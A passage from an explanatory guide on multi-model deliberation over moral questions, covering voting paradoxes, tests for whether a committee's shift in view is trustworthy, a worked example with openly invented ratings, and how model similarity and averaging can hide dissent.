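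No voting rule is perfect, even when members are independent and vote sincerely. Tillmann points to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose three members rank three policies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the committee chooses, a majority would prefer another one.

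Some designers assign one committee member to disagree. In the prompts for *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), one model chooses between two options in a moral scenario, and a second must defend the other option with a firmness of "3 out of 3". In the next round, both models are told to keep their positions. This guarantees an argument for each side, but it can't show whether either would persuade anyone.

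Qian instead told members to be hostile on some turns but left them free to change their answers. Members expressed far less agreement on those turns, but more than 90% of their final choices still matched their first choices. An assigned dissenter may still be useful for the objections it adds to the record, but its vote shouldn't count, because the designer chose how it would vote.

### Testing whether a shift deserves trust

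If a committee of models changes its view on a value question during a discussion, you can find out what the change depends on, even though there is no answer key to check the new view against.

| Test | What it can expose | What remains possible if the shift passes |
|---|---|---|
| Have the same members reconsider alone | A shift caused by answering again | The peers made the answer worse |
| Reverse the wording | A habit of agreeing with any statement | A bias that appears under both wordings |
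| Change the speaking order | A verdict that depends on who speaks first | A bias that all members share |
| Repeat with fresh groups | A chance result | A bias that recurs in every group |
| Repeat with other model families | A peculiarity of one model | Opinions that all the families learned from similar text |
| Show the verdicts without the arguments | Members following the majority | Persuasive but unsound arguments |
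| Have people check the decisive argument | False facts and faulty steps | A mistaken value judgment |

A new view can fail a test and still be better than the old one. For example, if members make the same shift when they reconsider alone, the discussion was unnecessary, but reconsidering may still have improved their view.

The two versions in the wording test must be exact opposites. "Euthanasia should be legal" and "euthanasia should not be legal" work, but "doctors who perform euthanasia should go to prison" adds the issue of punishment. Other changes of wording are also useful. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model applies an ethical stance consistently when the prompt changes but the underlying moral conflict does not.

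Getting the same verdict in a few repeated discussions is weaker evidence of a stable verdict than it seems. A group that reaches a certain verdict in only 55% of its discussions still has about a 5% chance of reaching it in five out of five. Ten out of ten is better evidence, since a group would have to reach the verdict about 74% of the time to have the same 5% chance. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once and warn that individual disputes could end differently in another run. Some models are also unstable. In their debates, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model but also failed to reach agreement most often.

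Researchers can test whether the arguments matter by removing them. They have done this with exam questions, as described earlier, but the method works equally well without an answer key. Qian ran a related test, replacing a peer's argument with meaningless text. An argument can weaken a model's support for its earlier reasoning without changing its answer, and a researcher who recorded only the answers would miss this.

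You can find the decisive argument by rerunning the discussion without the message that came just before the votes changed. If the votes no longer change, someone with the right expertise should check that message. In Zohny's second panel, a lawyer could check the claim about English law, and a doctor the survival figures. Neither could settle how to weigh a small gain in survival against a promise not to abandon a patient.

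The checkers may also be open to persuasion. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) studied how two models, one built on deontological principles and the other on utilitarian ones, affect people's moral views. As the title indicates, the study concluded that such models change those views. It would be sensible for checkers to write down their own view before they read the committee's arguments.

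### A worked committee

All the numbers in this example are invented. Five copies of a model rate their agreement with the statement "The hospital should move the ventilator to the patient with better prospects" from 1 to 7, once before discussing it and once after. In one test, the same copies start from the same first ratings but reconsider alone for as many rounds as the discussion lasted. In the other, fresh copies consider the statement "The hospital should not move the ventilator", both in discussion and alone.

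| | Ratings | Average | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should move", before | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.2 | – |
| "Should move", after discussion | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.6 | +1.4 |
| "Should move", after reconsidering alone | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.0 | +0.8 |
| "Should not move", before | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.8 | – |
| "Should not move", after discussion | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | +0.8 |
| "Should not move", after reconsidering alone | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.4 | +0.6 |

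The first two rows look like strong group polarization. The group leaned slightly towards moving the ventilator, then shifted 1.4 points further that way, and three members ended above the initial range. A user might conclude that the discussion had produced a good case for moving it.

The solo test shows that 0.8 of the 1.4 points would have appeared without any discussion. That leaves 0.6 points for the influence of peers.

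The wording test further lowers the estimated change of view, because discussion also made members agree more with the opposite statement. If a tendency to agree and a change of view add together, as assumed for the Ship of Theseus simulations, the tendency to agree is the average of the two shifts, (1.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.1 points, and the change of view is half their difference, (1.4 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.3 points. The same calculation for the copies that reconsidered alone gives a change of view of (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.1 points.

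Discussion therefore accounts for only 0.2 of the original 1.4 points of change. That is equivalent to one of the five members moving by one point, which could easily be chance, so this discussion is not a good reason for the user to move the ventilator.

If the solo ratings had instead stayed at 4.2 and 3.8, and agreement with "should not move" had fallen to 2.4 after discussion, the full 1.4-point shift would have been a change of view that depended on discussion. It would then be worth repeating the experiment with new groups and finding the argument that caused the shift.

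### What mixing and averaging can hide

Models from different companies can give the same answers to value questions, so combining them may not provide independent opinions. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models chose to pull the lever in the trolley dilemma, and the other declined to choose. When pressed to decide, all eight approved of Heinz, a man in a standard dilemma who steals a drug to save his dying wife. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1, which come from companies in different countries, both strongly favoured clearing the person who had posted the dispute.

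When models in a committee agree on a value question, their answers may be right, or the models may have learned from similar text and from developers with similar ideas of a good answer. Adding more models of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct. On exam questions, researchers can measure how often two models make the same mistake, but on value questions they can only measure how often the models agree.

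Assigned personas make a panel look more varied than it is. In each of Zohny's panels, the same model played all six members, so they could share false beliefs about survival rates or English law while arguing for different theories. Zohny also warns that a panel may never notice an injustice if no member speaks for the people affected.

Averaging a committee's ratings hides disagreement. Suppose four members rate an operation 6 out of 7, and the fifth rates it 1 because the case notes record that the patient refused consent. The average is 5, the same as if all five had rated it 5. The fifth rating may reflect the only fact that matters, but the average doesn't show the objection, and a majority vote would ignore it too.

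Discussion lets that member make its case, but models in a minority usually give way. In the self-driving car dilemmas, Todorov and colleagues found that a model that began in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote, after controlling for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments. Qwen3's first votes were closer to people's preferences than any other model's, with a gap of 0.11. It was also the model most often in the minority, and after discussion its gap was 0.32, about the same as the other models'. Its first votes weren't necessarily right, but a user who saw only the group's decisions would not have known that it had disagreed. The user would see the objection about consent only if the committee published each member's first answer and reasons along with the final result.
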